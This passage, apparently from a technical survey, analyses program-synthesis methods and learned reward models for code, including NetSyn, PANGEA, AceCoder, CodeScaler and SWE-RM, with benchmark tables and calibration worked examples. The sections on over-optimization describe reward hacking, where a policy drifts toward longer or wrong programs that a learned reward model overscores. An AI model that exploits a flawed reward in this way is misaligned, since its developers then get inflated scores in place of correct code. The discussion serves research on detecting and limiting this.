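Mandal and colleagues measured the budget in candidate programs because they wanted to compare the algorithms rather than their implementations. They acknowledge that NetSyn is usually slower than the other neural systems, though their timings show this mainly for easy programs. The easiest fifth of the five-function programs took DeepCoder, PCCoder and RobustFill about a second each, compared with 12 or 13 seconds for NetSyn. But PCCoder took 357 seconds and RobustFill 472 to find half of the programs, while NetSyn took about 175. NetSyn took between six and twelve hours to find 90%, depending on which score it used.

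The comparison with edit distance depends more on the choice of budget. To find 70% of the five-function programs, edit distance took 492 seconds and used 73% of its candidate budget, while NetSyn took between 1,671 and 2,825 seconds but used only 13% to 22%. That works out to roughly 4,500 candidates per second for edit distance and about 250 for NetSyn. The experiment does not show how many programs edit distance would have found given as much time as NetSyn, though running NetSyn on graphics processors might close much of the speed gap.

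### Variants that failed

Predicting closeness as a continuous number made the search worse because the predictions clustered around the middle of the range. Roulette-wheel selection depends on differences between scores, and it picks a program that scores 2.6 only 8% more often than one that scores 2.4.

The researchers also trained a network to rank a set of programs directly, as a genetic algorithm only needs to know which programs are better. The network's rankings were no more accurate than those from the predicted scores, though the researchers suggest that a different implementation might work.

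A two-stage version first predicted whether a program's closeness was zero, then scored only the programs that passed. Mistakes in the first stage removed too many good programs. Another version predicted which pairs of functions occurred next to each other. More than 99% of the 1,681 possible pairs were absent, and results for programs that return an integer fell by up to 90%.

### What closeness measures

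In NetSyn's language, at least two programs can find the smallest number in a list using only two functions. One sorts the list and takes the first item. The other computes a running minimum and takes the last item. They return the same result for every list but have no function in common, so their closeness is 0 under both CF and LCS.

Both the sorting program and the running minimum would have produced these examples, so the examples don't determine which one is the hidden target. At best, a network can learn how close a candidate is likely to be to a random program that fits the examples. When very different programs fit, this estimate averages over all of them.

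A low score for a correct program does no harm, because the search stops as soon as any program reproduces the examples. But a low score for a nearly correct program can lead the search to discard it before it is fixed. For example, a program that takes the last item of a running *maximum* needs only one replacement to become correct, but it shares nothing with the sorting version. If the network favors sorting, it may score this program low, and the search may discard it.

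Closeness is more useful when one wrong function ruins the output. The version of the example program that keeps the negative numbers returns none of the right numbers, but its closeness is still 3 out of 4, and one mutation can repair it. Closeness estimates how much of a program the search still has to change, rather than how well the program works. Predicting closeness is probably harder when the mistake comes early, because every later result in the trace is then wrong too.

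CF can mislead the search even about how many changes a program needs. The program Reverse, Sort, Map(×2), Count(odd) also shares three of its four functions with the target, but it needs two replacements to become correct. It always returns 0 because doubled numbers are never odd.

### Beyond short, random programs

NetSyn's test programs were random, like its training programs, so the results are good evidence about unseen programs of the same kind but not about tasks that people care about. But some test programs were longer than any in training, and the share of programs that NetSyn found fell by about 30 percentage points between lengths 5 and 10.

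A general-purpose language would make every part of the method harder. Many random edits to a Python program would stop it from running, and a loop can make its trace thousands of steps long. The elements a program shares with the solution would also be less informative, because almost every Python program contains assignments and brackets, while a single function in NetSyn's language can sort a whole list. Similarity to the solution is a poor guide to correctness even when the solution is known, and NetSyn has to predict that similarity without knowing the solution.

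Mandal's later work returned to scoring programs by the distance between outputs. *Synthesizing Programs with Continuous Optimization* (Mandal, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presented Genesys, which uses the same language but represents each position in a program by a real number. It divides the number line into 41 intervals, one per function. A method called CMA-ES samples sets of numbers from a normal distribution, converts them into programs and ranks the programs by their output error. It then shifts the distribution towards the numbers that produced the best programs, and restarts if it gets stuck.

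Within a fixed time, Genesys found on average 28.1% more programs of ten functions than six earlier methods, including NetSyn. Because that figure averages over all six, it isn't the size of Genesys's advantage over NetSyn. The time limit also favours scores that take little computation, while NetSyn's budget didn't count that computation. Still, a better search procedure apparently made up for much of the weakness of output distance. Mandal's 2023 research proposal keeps both systems and adds a separate project on extracting software settings from manuals.

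Predicting how close a program is to a correct one has also worked for programs that draw shapes. In *Diffusion On Syntax Trees For Program Synthesis*, Kapur, Jenner and Russell (2024) trained one network to repair these programs and a second to predict the edit distance between two programs from their images. The second network guided a search that kept the most promising programs at each step. This search needed to draw fewer images to solve problems than earlier methods or the repair network alone.

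Kapur and colleagues' results suggest a better training set than random pairs of programs. In a simplified drawing language, their repair network learned best when 20% of its examples were pairs of unrelated programs and the rest were pairs only one to five small mutations apart. They caution that their languages have no variables or loops and that graphics may suit the method unusually well, since moving a circle in the program, for instance, simply moves it in the image.

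### Learning from intermediate results

A program can compute something useful and then fail to use it. For example, a program meant to decide whether most bits in a list are ones might count the ones correctly but always return "true". Tests that check only the output don't measure this partial progress. In *Pattern-Guided Genetic Programming*, Krawiec and Swan (2013) look for useful intermediate results with a method called PANGEA, which needs neither a target program nor a training set of other programs.

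PANGEA runs each candidate on all the tests and records its last few intermediate states. It then trains a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the data, to predict the *right* output from these states. If a small tree succeeds, the program has computed something relevant, even if its own output is wrong. With $f(p)$ as the share of $n$ tests that program $p$ fails, $l(p)$ as the number of nodes in the tree and $e(p)$ as the number of tests that the tree gets wrong, the score is

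$$f_P(p) = f(p) \times \log_2(l(p)+1) \times \frac{e(p)+1}{n+1}$$

Lower scores are better, and a program that passes every test gets 0. For example, if one program fails six of 12 tests and its three-node tree makes eight errors, its score is $0.5 \times 2 \times 9/13 \approx 0.69$. If a second program fails eight of the tests but its five-node tree makes only three errors, its score is $0.67 \times 2.58 \times 4/13 \approx 0.53$. The second program gets the better score although it fails more tests.

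This happened in a run on the majority task. The best program of the sixth generation failed more tests than its predecessor, but its tree's errors fell from 8.4 to 3.5. By the eighth generation, a tree could predict every answer. The search then gradually corrected the output until it found a solution in generation 20.

Krawiec and Swan compared PANGEA with ordinary genetic programming on six tasks in two sizes, with 100 runs each. PANGEA raised the success rate from 20% to 76% on the smaller version of checking whether a list is sorted, and from 20% to 70% on the larger version of the majority task. On three of the larger tasks, neither method succeeded in any run. When they removed the tree's errors from the score, most of the advantage disappeared, so the improvement didn't come merely from adding noise to the search.

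The tasks were chosen to suit decision trees, and the method failed on one that didn't, computing factorials. Every input to that task has a different correct output, so the tree can memorize the output for each input, and almost every program then looks useful.

Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly call the wider approach behavioural program synthesis. *Behavioral Programming*, by Krawiec and O'Reilly, treats test failures, program size, tree size and tree errors as four separate goals, rather than multiplying everything into one number as before. It also uses the trees to pick out useful program parts, stores up to 50 of them, and inserts them into other programs.

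This version had the best average rank for success across 35 tasks. Its lead over ordinary genetic programming with a population ten times as large was not statistically significant, but it usually took less time. Compared with ordinary genetic programming with the same population, its success rate was higher on 16 of the 18 tasks with discrete outputs and equal on the other two. On the 17 tasks of fitting a formula to numbers, it was higher on four, lower on six and equal on seven. Krawiec and Swan had expected the problem to be less severe on these tasks, because numerical error can shrink gradually and so already indicates when a wrong program is improving.

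## Predicting correctness without running the program

NetSyn has to run a candidate program before scoring it, because its network takes the program's results as input. Other reward models score a program from only its text and a task description, without running it. Researchers still need tests to label the training programs for such a model. Once trained, the model can score programs for tasks that have no tests.

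The reward model has to predict from the program's text what an evaluator would observe by running it. This can be hard. A model that has mainly learned what good code looks like may score the insertion sort with the reversed comparison as highly as the correct one.

### Labels from model-written tests

*AceCoder* started from about 124,000 entries in existing collections of Python questions, many of them hard to test as written. The researchers built their training pairs in four steps:

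1. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in a stricter format and proposed about 20 tests for it.
2. A stronger coding model wrote one program per question. The researchers deleted every test that this program failed, and then every question with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,149 questions with about 16 tests each.
3. They sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the model they later turned into the reward model, and ran them on the tests.
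4. They paired a better program with a worse one if the pass ratios $s^+$ and $s^-$ met three conditions:

$$s^+ > 0.8, \qquad s^- > 0, \qquad s^+ - s^- > 0.4$$

With 16 tests, the better program must pass at least 13. The worse one must pass at least one, and at least seven fewer than the better one. Because the gap is at least seven, one or two faulty tests can't reverse which program is labeled better. The rule excludes programs that pass no tests, since many of them fail because of a small syntax error or a missing package.

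However, the rule pairs a program that passes all 16 tests only with programs that pass between one and nine. A program that fails a single test is never the worse program in a pair, so the reward model isn't trained to score these near misses below correct programs, which best-of-N selection often requires.

The filter in step 2 relies on a program that may be wrong, but removing the filter lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B with best-of-16 selection from 47.7 to 45.2.

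### Better at selecting than at training

AceCoder's 7-billion-parameter reward model, AceCodeRM, improved all three policies the researchers tested it on. The table shows averages over nine benchmark scores. The second column gives the average for the single program a policy writes when it always picks the most probable token, and the last column is for a perfect selector.

| Policy | Most probable program | Random sample | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Perfect choice from 64 |
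|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.8 | 22.4 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 36.4 | 47.7 | 49.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 57.8 | 78.9 |

When choosing among 64 samples, the reward model closed 43% of the gap between random and perfect selection for Mistral, 36% for Llama and 24% for Qwen, the policy it was built from.

Much of the reward model's performance came from that starting model. When the researchers built the reward model from Llama instead, the best-of-16 average for Llama's programs was 41.6, barely above the 40.9 for the most probable program. For Qwen's programs it was 54.0, worse than not selecting at all. Three general-purpose reward models scored between 37.3 and 42.5 on Llama's programs.

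The researchers then trained policies with reinforcement learning, using either AceCodeRM or a binary reward from the tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Trained on AceCodeRM | Trained on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the reward model added 2.4 points when it was used to select from 16 programs, but only 0.1 points when it was used as a training reward. The two differences of 0.6 points between the rewards could easily be chance, but the 3.2-point gap for the base model is less likely to be. On one part of BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that use many software libraries, training with AceCodeRM as the reward lowered the base model's score from 45.8 to 41.9, while training with the tests as the reward raised it to 48.6.

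*AceCoder* attributes the worse results to potential reward hacking but doesn't test this explanation. It's also possible that the reward model judged the base model's programs inaccurately because it was trained on programs from the instruction-tuned version.

### How CodeScaler works

The reward model in *CodeScaler* learns from stricter labels, and its training programs come from a policy that is itself still learning. The researchers built it as follows:

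1. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 250 steps with GRPO and a binary execution reward, sampling eight programs per problem. The 24,000 problems, which all had verified tests, came from a dataset called DeepCoder (unrelated to the 2017 system of that name).
2. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps and paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. This gave 52,574 pairs.
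3. They added mismatched pairs, in which the worse program was written for a different problem. These made up roughly 30% of the data.
4. They trained an existing general reward model, SkyworkRM, on all these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The mismatched pairs are meant to stop a policy from getting high scores for good code that solves a different problem. On a held-out set that included such code, adding the pairs raised the AUC from 0.911 to 0.990. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen wrong one.) Raising the share of mismatched pairs to 50% did not improve results further. The researchers did not train a policy without the mismatched pairs, so the effect of these pairs on reinforcement learning is unknown.

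A test suite rejects broken code automatically, but a reward model may give it a high score. CodeScaler therefore checks each response before scoring it. The response must contain exactly one block of code, and the code must have valid syntax. If $z$ is the reward model's score for program $c$ on problem $q$, the training reward is

$$R'(q,c) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+e^{z}) & \text{if } c \text{ is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

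The logarithm keeps programs in the same order and makes every valid program's reward positive. A score of 10 stays almost exactly 10, a score of 0 becomes 0.69, and a score of −5 becomes 0.007. At the start of training, 32.2% of the sampled programs had negative scores. If the researchers had given invalid code a 0 and left the other scores unchanged, it could have outranked many of these programs.

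The transformation compresses the differences between low scores. Where this compression begins is partly arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss. Scores of −3, −1 and 1 become 0.05, 0.31 and 1.31, so the upper gap is almost four times the lower one. If you first add 5 to each score, the two gaps stay nearly equal.

### CodeScaler against test results

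The researchers trained two base models on three sets of problems, once with a binary execution reward and once with CodeScaler. The table gives averages over four benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and Codeforces. Before training, the 8B model averaged 24.96 and the 14B model 31.79.

| Training problems | Policy | Execution reward | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder, verified tests | 8B | 37.01 | 38.56 |
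| DeepCoder, verified tests | 14B | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode, generated tests | 8B | 33.54 | 35.26 |
| KodCode, generated tests | 14B | 37.73 | 39.44 |
| rStarCoder, generated tests | 8B | 35.43 | 36.07 |
| rStarCoder, generated tests | 14B | 38.42 | 40.60 |

*CodeScaler* reports no repeated training runs or error bars for these results, so the size of each lead is uncertain. On the 239 CodeContests problems, the 8B model's lead on DeepCoder is about five problems and the 14B model's is about twelve. The better evidence is that CodeScaler had the higher average in all six comparisons and the higher score in 21 of the 24 benchmark results behind them. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because they share one reward model and one set of test problems.

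The DeepCoder rows also slightly favor the reward model, because it had already seen correct and incorrect programs for many of the same problems. The other four rows at least partly avoid this problem, and the lead there is between 0.64 and 2.18 points. The comparison also leaves out the full training run with an execution reward that was needed to produce CodeScaler's labels.

The researchers credit the gains to a denser signal. A binary reward gives eight failing programs the same score, but a learned score can distinguish between them. They didn't test this explanation, and density alone is probably not enough, because the pass ratio is also denser than a binary reward and didn't help in Li and colleagues' experiments.

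Weak tests are another possible explanation. In one rStarCoder problem, the program must count the ways to plant a row of flowers for values of $n$ from 3 to 30, but the tests stop at 9. A program that tries the arrangements one by one passes every test. It needs at most about 33,000 final steps for $n = 9$ but up to $10^{17}$ for $n = 30$, so it wouldn't finish in time. A reward model could learn to recognize from its text that such a program is too slow, but *CodeScaler* doesn't show whether its model does.

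### Where the improvement comes from

CodeScaler's improvement over SkyworkRM, the model it starts from, comes more from its training pairs than from its validity check and score transformation. When SkyworkRM was used directly as the reward on DeepCoder, the 8B policy averaged 29.33. Adding the check and the transformation raised the average by about 2.7 points, to 32.0. Replacing SkyworkRM with CodeScaler then raised it by about 6.6 points, to 38.56. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the transformation.

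The quality of the tests used to label the programs also mattered. The researchers trained a second reward model on programs labelled with KodCode's generated tests, then used each reward model to train a policy on rStarCoder.

| Reward on rStarCoder | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler, labels from verified tests | 24.50 | 30.75 | 15.95 |
| CodeScaler, labels from KodCode tests | 23.79 | 28.19 | 11.58 |
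| rStarCoder's own tests | 23.30 | 29.44 | 13.19 |

The reward model did worse than direct execution on two of the three benchmarks when its labels came from the weaker tests. Its advantage over generated tests therefore seems to depend on labels from better tests.

Strict labels did slightly better on average, but not on every benchmark. The "pass ratio" version of CodeScaler counted a program as correct if it passed more than 70% of its tests. It scored 4.81 points lower than the strict version on MBPP, but 1.10 higher on CodeContests and 1.83 higher on Codeforces. Looser labels may therefore help on contest problems, where fully correct programs are rarer, though these results come from single runs, which aren't enough to be sure.

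### Training without tests

*CodeScaler* reports as a main result that the reward model improved the 8B policy by 14.64 points "without requiring any test cases". This run used 24,000 problems from DeepCoder and 20,000 new ones written by GPT-4o, and the average score reached 39.60.

The 14.64-point gain is relative to the untrained base model. Training on the 24,000 DeepCoder problems alone accounted for 13.60 points, and the score rose another 1.04 points, from 38.56 to 39.60, when the 20,000 untested problems were added. Most of that increase came from Codeforces, while the CodeContests score fell slightly. Without repeated runs, a change of this size might be due to chance rather than the new problems.

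Training may have been too short to show the full effect of the new problems. By default, the researchers trained for 250 steps with a batch size of 128. If that means 128 problems per step, the policy trained on 32,000 problems, less than one pass through the combined set.

The reward model's labels also came from verified tests, and more than half of the training problems had supplied those labels. The experiment shows that a policy can train on new problems without tests once someone has tested programs for many similar problems. This is still useful because writing 20,000 problems takes much less effort than writing reliable tests for them.

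### Speed and accuracy in selection

CodeScaler's AUC was 0.879 on programs from DeepCoder training runs. Correct programs scored 10.94 on average and wrong ones 3.77. The programs were written for the same problems that supplied the reward model's labels, and *CodeScaler* doesn't describe the programs as held out, so accuracy on new problems may be lower.

Choosing from a group is harder than comparing a pair. If the scores of correct and wrong programs followed two bell curves of equal width, the reward model, with its AUC of 0.879, would score the only correct program among eight highest about 60% of the time. In the actual groups, the highest-scoring program was correct 79.8% of the time, but these include groups with several correct programs and possibly some where every program was correct.

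The reward model also helped other policies. On CodeContests, using it to select from eight programs raised the score of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 18.41 to 25.10 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 15.90 to 21.76. In a test of five programming languages, it matched or beat SkyworkRM in each, by at most about three of the 164 problems. Most of its ability to judge Java or C++ probably comes from SkyworkRM rather than from the new pairs.

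The clearest advantage of predicting correctness without running the program is speed. CodeScaler took 0.31 seconds per problem to score eight programs. CURE, the test-based method by Wang and colleagues, took 3.20 seconds to write eight tests and run them, with comparable accuracy. These times exclude writing the eight programs, which takes equally long for both methods. If that takes 10 seconds, the total falls from 13.2 to 10.3 seconds, or by 22%.

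### Labels from a language-model judge

*CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) removes unit tests from the labelling stage too. It generates code with Monte Carlo tree search, guided by language models. Such a search builds a tree of possible continuations, tries the promising branches more often, and uses the results to update its estimates for earlier steps. A language model judges the execution traces, and its judgements become the reward model's labels.

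The labels are then only as accurate as the judge. Like a model that writes tests, the judge can misread a task and approve every program that makes the same mistake. But a test is easier for a person to check, because it consists of one input and one expected output.

Xia and colleagues compared their reward model with rewards from generated unit tests. The model card for *CodeRM-NT* gives these averages over six benchmark scores:

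| Policy | Generated unit tests | CodeRM-NT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 47.4 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 57.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.1 | 72.7 |

All five averages are higher with CodeRM-NT, but by at most one point. Of the 30 individual scores that make up these averages, 19 are higher with CodeRM-NT, eight are lower and three are equal. Xia and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which is true of the averages but not of the individual benchmarks. The results suggest that a judge can replace generated tests without a loss, but they don't show that it can replace verified tests, which is a harder comparison.

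Xia and colleagues also used the scores to sort the training problems by difficulty, and found that training in this order improved the policies further.

### How a policy exploits a learned score

Every learned reward model scores some programs too highly, and training the policy on those scores makes such programs more common, as it does with false passes. The reward model is then used on more and more programs of the kind it misjudges. This can happen even if the policy does not represent the reward model or intend to deceive it.

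Because GRPO rescales the scores in each group, a small error in a score can cause a large update. Suppose all eight programs for a problem are wrong. If seven score 3.7 and a longer but no better one scores 3.9, the policy learns to write longer programs. This can also happen when all eight are correct, so the policy may keep writing longer programs for problems it has already solved.

CodeScaler may be biased toward longer responses. In 347 groups, the highest-scoring program was wrong. These programs were 28% longer than the highest-scoring programs that were right, and the reasoning that came with them was 38% longer. In 166 groups, the lowest-scoring program was correct, and those responses were half as long as the lowest-scoring wrong ones.

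In one example, a program must count the swaps needed to move all black balls to the right of all white ones. A correct program of 278 characters, which adds up the number of black balls to the left of each white ball, scored about 4.0. A wrong program of 661 characters, which counts the black balls to the right instead, scored 7.5. For one black ball followed by two white ones, the answer is 2, but the wrong program returns 0.

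The researchers conclude that the reward model partly relies on length. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they compare programs for different problems. Hard problems need longer programs and lead to more wrong ones, so highly scored wrong programs would be longer even if length did not affect the reward model's scores. A better test would be to lengthen a program without changing what it does and check whether its score rises.

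Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The same happened with best-of-N selection.

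AceCoder reports weak evidence of this. Its MBPP score after selection fell from 76.5 to 76.2 to 74.6 as the number of programs Llama generated per problem rose from 16 to 32 to 64, even though a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct program. On most other benchmarks, selecting from 64 programs gave a higher score than selecting from 16.

To identify over-optimization in a training run, you need to see the learned score rise while the share of correct programs falls. Two of the reward models in CodeScaler's experiments failed on the 44,000 problems, but neither is a confirmed case:

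- With SkyworkRM, training collapsed. Responses became extremely long and the reward dropped rapidly. A policy that exploits its reward model should get a *higher* reward, so this looks more like unstable training. The average of 30.98 comes from the best version saved before the collapse.
- With AceCodeRM, the policy got steadily worse throughout training, and its best reported average was 32.43. This fits over-optimization better, but *CodeScaler* doesn't describe what happened to the reward.

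With CodeScaler as the reward, the learned score and the share of correct programs both rose steadily when the researchers extended the DeepCoder run from 250 to 650 steps. This is good evidence against over-optimization up to that point, but correctness could still decline with more training. They also kept GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, which some newer methods drop, because it made training on learned scores more stable. Another safeguard is to keep test results as part of the reward, as SWE-RM does.

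A reward model's ability to select programs was a poor predictor of how well it trained a policy. The table compares selection and training for five reward models. The last column shows the 8B policy's average score after training on DeepCoder.

| Reward model | Best of 8 | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |
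| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 44.15 | 38.56 |

(Another of the paper's tables gives 42.88 instead of 44.15 for the largest model, which would still put it first.)

SkyworkRM was better at selecting programs than the two smaller versions of CodeScaler but was a much worse training reward. The missing validity check explains only part of this, since SkyworkRM reached just 32.0 with the check and the transformation. In training, unlike in selection, the policy shifts towards whatever scores well, including kinds of programs absent from the reward model's training data. CodeScaler was trained on programs that a policy generated during its own training, which probably prepared it better for this shift. Choosing between these models by their best-of-8 results would have favoured SkyworkRM over the 1.7B version of CodeScaler and led to a policy about six points worse.

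## What a reward model must get right for training

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case than SkyworkRM of a reward model that selects programs better than it trains a policy. Two of the paper's reward models for software repair were about equally good at selection, but one trained a policy smoothly and the other made training collapse. The paper proposes that a training reward needs two abilities that selection doesn't test.

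### Ranking, separation and calibration

For best-of-N selection, a reward model only has to rank a correct candidate first among the candidates for the same task. Separation is the ability to score correct candidates above wrong ones in general. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, often after pooling the candidates for all tasks. A model is well calibrated if its scores are reliable as probabilities, so that about 70% of the programs it scores near 0.7 are correct.

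To compute the calibration error, Shum and colleagues sort $n$ candidates into ten bins by score. For each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between the share of correct candidates, $\mathrm{acc}$, and the average score, $\mathrm{conf}$, and then average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose two reward models each score three programs for two tasks, and one program per task is correct.

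| | Task 1, correct | Task 1, wrong | Task 2, correct | Task 2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7 |

Both models select the correct program for both tasks. Pooling the tasks gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong program. Model A orders all eight correctly, so its AUC is 1. Model B scores the correct program for task 1 below both wrong programs for task 2, so its AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. With one bin for each distinct score, the calibration errors are 0.17 for A and 0.45 for B, though six programs are far too few for a real estimate.

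Halving all of A's scores would leave its selections and AUC unchanged but make its probabilities wrong. Conversely, a model that scored all six programs at one third would be perfectly calibrated, since a third of them are correct, but its AUC would be 0.5.

### Scoring a whole repair attempt

SWE-RM, the reward model that Shum and colleagues built, judges the work of coding agents. An agent reads a bug report, opens files, runs commands and edits the code, often over dozens of steps, and finally submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. SWE-RM reads the record of all these steps together with the patch, and answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the problem. If the model gives the two answers probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$, the score is

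$$s = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The reward model learns from individually labelled attempts, not pairs. The labels come from tests that fail on the original code and should pass after the repair.

The researchers collected more than 400,000 attempts by two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4 on four collections of repair tasks, of which about 100,000 were usable. They removed tasks that no attempt had solved, because the tests for such tasks are often unfair. This filter probably also removes some of the hardest fair tasks, and it can't detect tests that accept wrong repairs.

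The evaluation used 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Selecting among them with SWE-RM raised the share of solved tasks from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

Selection improved greatly with context length, the amount of text the model can process at once. With 32,000 tokens, the model could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and selection for Qwen3-Coder-Max reached 67.4%, hardly better than no selection. With 128,000 tokens, the model could score 99.5% of them and selection reached 73.0%. With 256,000, it could score all of them and selection reached 74.4%.

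Beyond 25,000 training examples, more data improved selection little but still affected calibration, and the scores of correct and wrong attempts continued to move apart. A model trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of a model trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse when there were more attempts to choose from.

The ratio of successes to failures in the training data also affected calibration more than selection. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, training on two successes per failure gave a calibration error of 0.080 and a selection result of 62.0%, while training on one success per eight failures gave 0.349 and 60.2%. This is probably because a model learns from that ratio how common success is. The odds of success are 16 times lower in the second mixture, so an attempt that would have scored 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) might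 score only 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4). This shift makes the probabilities wrong but doesn't change the order of the attempts.

Attempts from several policies gave better calibration than attempts from one. The calibration error was 0.033 for a mixture of policies, 0.148 for the evaluated Qwen model alone and 0.113 for Claude alone. Of the task collections, SWE-rebench alone gave the highest AUC and SWE-smith alone gave the lowest calibration error. The final mixture is mostly SWE-rebench, plus tasks from the other collections.

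### Equal at selection, different in training

The collapse occurred in an early experiment that compared two smaller reward models. The table shows how the researchers trained these two and a third model, which they later used as an example of poor calibration. The model names in the table are descriptive.

| Reward model | Examples | Successes to failures | Source of attempts | Source of tasks |
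|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-data | 20,000 | 2:1 | Several models | Several collections |
| Claude-data | 20,000 | 1:4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-rebench |
| Small-data | 5,000 | 1:2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-rebench |

The mixed-data model improved selection by 4.7 percentage points and the Claude-data model by 4.5. But the mixed-data model's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third as large. When used as the reward, the mixed-data model produced steady improvement, while training with the Claude-data model became unstable and eventually collapsed.

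Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to AUC and calibration. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either, because the two reward models were trained on different mixtures of successes, policies and tasks, and the evidence comes from a single pair of training runs.

The source of the attempts alone could explain the collapse. The Claude-data model was trained only on Claude's attempts, but the policy in training was a Qwen model. CodeScaler, which worked well for training policies, was itself trained on programs written by a policy in training. Shum and colleagues also trained the policy without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a weak reward model could probably do more damage.

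### Adding the score to the test result

In the main training experiment, the researchers combined the learned score $s$ with the test result:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the attempt passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt never gets a higher reward than a successful one. This avoids the main problem with weighted sums and, unlike a strict gate, still provides a signal when every attempt fails.

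The learned score can still change which attempts training encourages. Suppose one attempt passes with a score of 0.5, and three fail with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The advantages are +1.44, +0.42, −0.93 and −0.93, so training makes the failed attempt that scored 0.9 more likely. With a binary reward, all three failures would have had an advantage of −0.58. Encouraging the failed attempt helps if it was a good repair that the tests wrongly rejected, or was close to a good repair. It does harm if the reward model was wrong.

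The policy started from Qwen3-30B-A3B after some training on recorded agent attempts. It wrote 16 attempts per task and learned with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, training with the combined reward produced a policy that solved 54.8% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 51.8% when training used test results alone. Training with SWE-RM's score alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result. The table shows the percentages on four other benchmarks.

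| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Small-data model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The three-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is about 15 tasks, which could partly be due to chance. The smaller leads on all four other benchmarks make a real improvement more likely. But some of the gain may come from the combined reward's penalty for unfinished attempts, since Shum and colleagues describe the alternative as using test results alone.

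Some of SWE-RM's gain may also come from breaking ties, whether or not its scores carry information. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) tested this for a different reward model that ranks answers. Ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3%. Keeping correct answers above wrong ones but ordering the answers within each class at random raised the average to 37.5%, and using the learned ranking raised it to 38.0%. If those differences are real, about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on what the ranking model had learned. The same control for SWE-RM would shuffle its scores separately among the successful attempts and among the failed ones.

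Training a policy with the small-data model gave results roughly half as good as training with SWE-RM. Shum and colleagues call the small-data model poorly calibrated, but it also had a lower AUC and was trained on about a twentieth as much data, all of it from Claude's attempts. The result shows that a bad reward model can seriously harm a policy, but not which of these faults was responsible.

### What the group average removes

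Group-relative training computes advantages by comparing scores within each task, so a reward model can be far too generous on one task and far too strict on another without changing any advantage. In the two-task example, model B scores every program for task 2 exactly 0.5 higher than its counterpart for task 1. After normalization, its advantages for both tasks are +1.22 for the correct program and 0 and −1.22 for the wrong ones. Model A's advantages are +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84 for task 1, and similar for task 2. Both models rank the programs correctly within each task, although A has an AUC of 1 and B has an AUC of 0.75. The updates differ somewhat because A discourages both wrong programs, while B discourages only one.

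The pooled AUC on SWE-bench Verified pairs each correct attempt with every wrong attempt at any of the 500 tasks. Almost all of these pairs compare attempts at different tasks, a comparison never made in training. If all tasks were equally hard, one in 500 pairs would come from the same task. The actual share is smaller because easy tasks have most of the correct attempts and few of the wrong ones.

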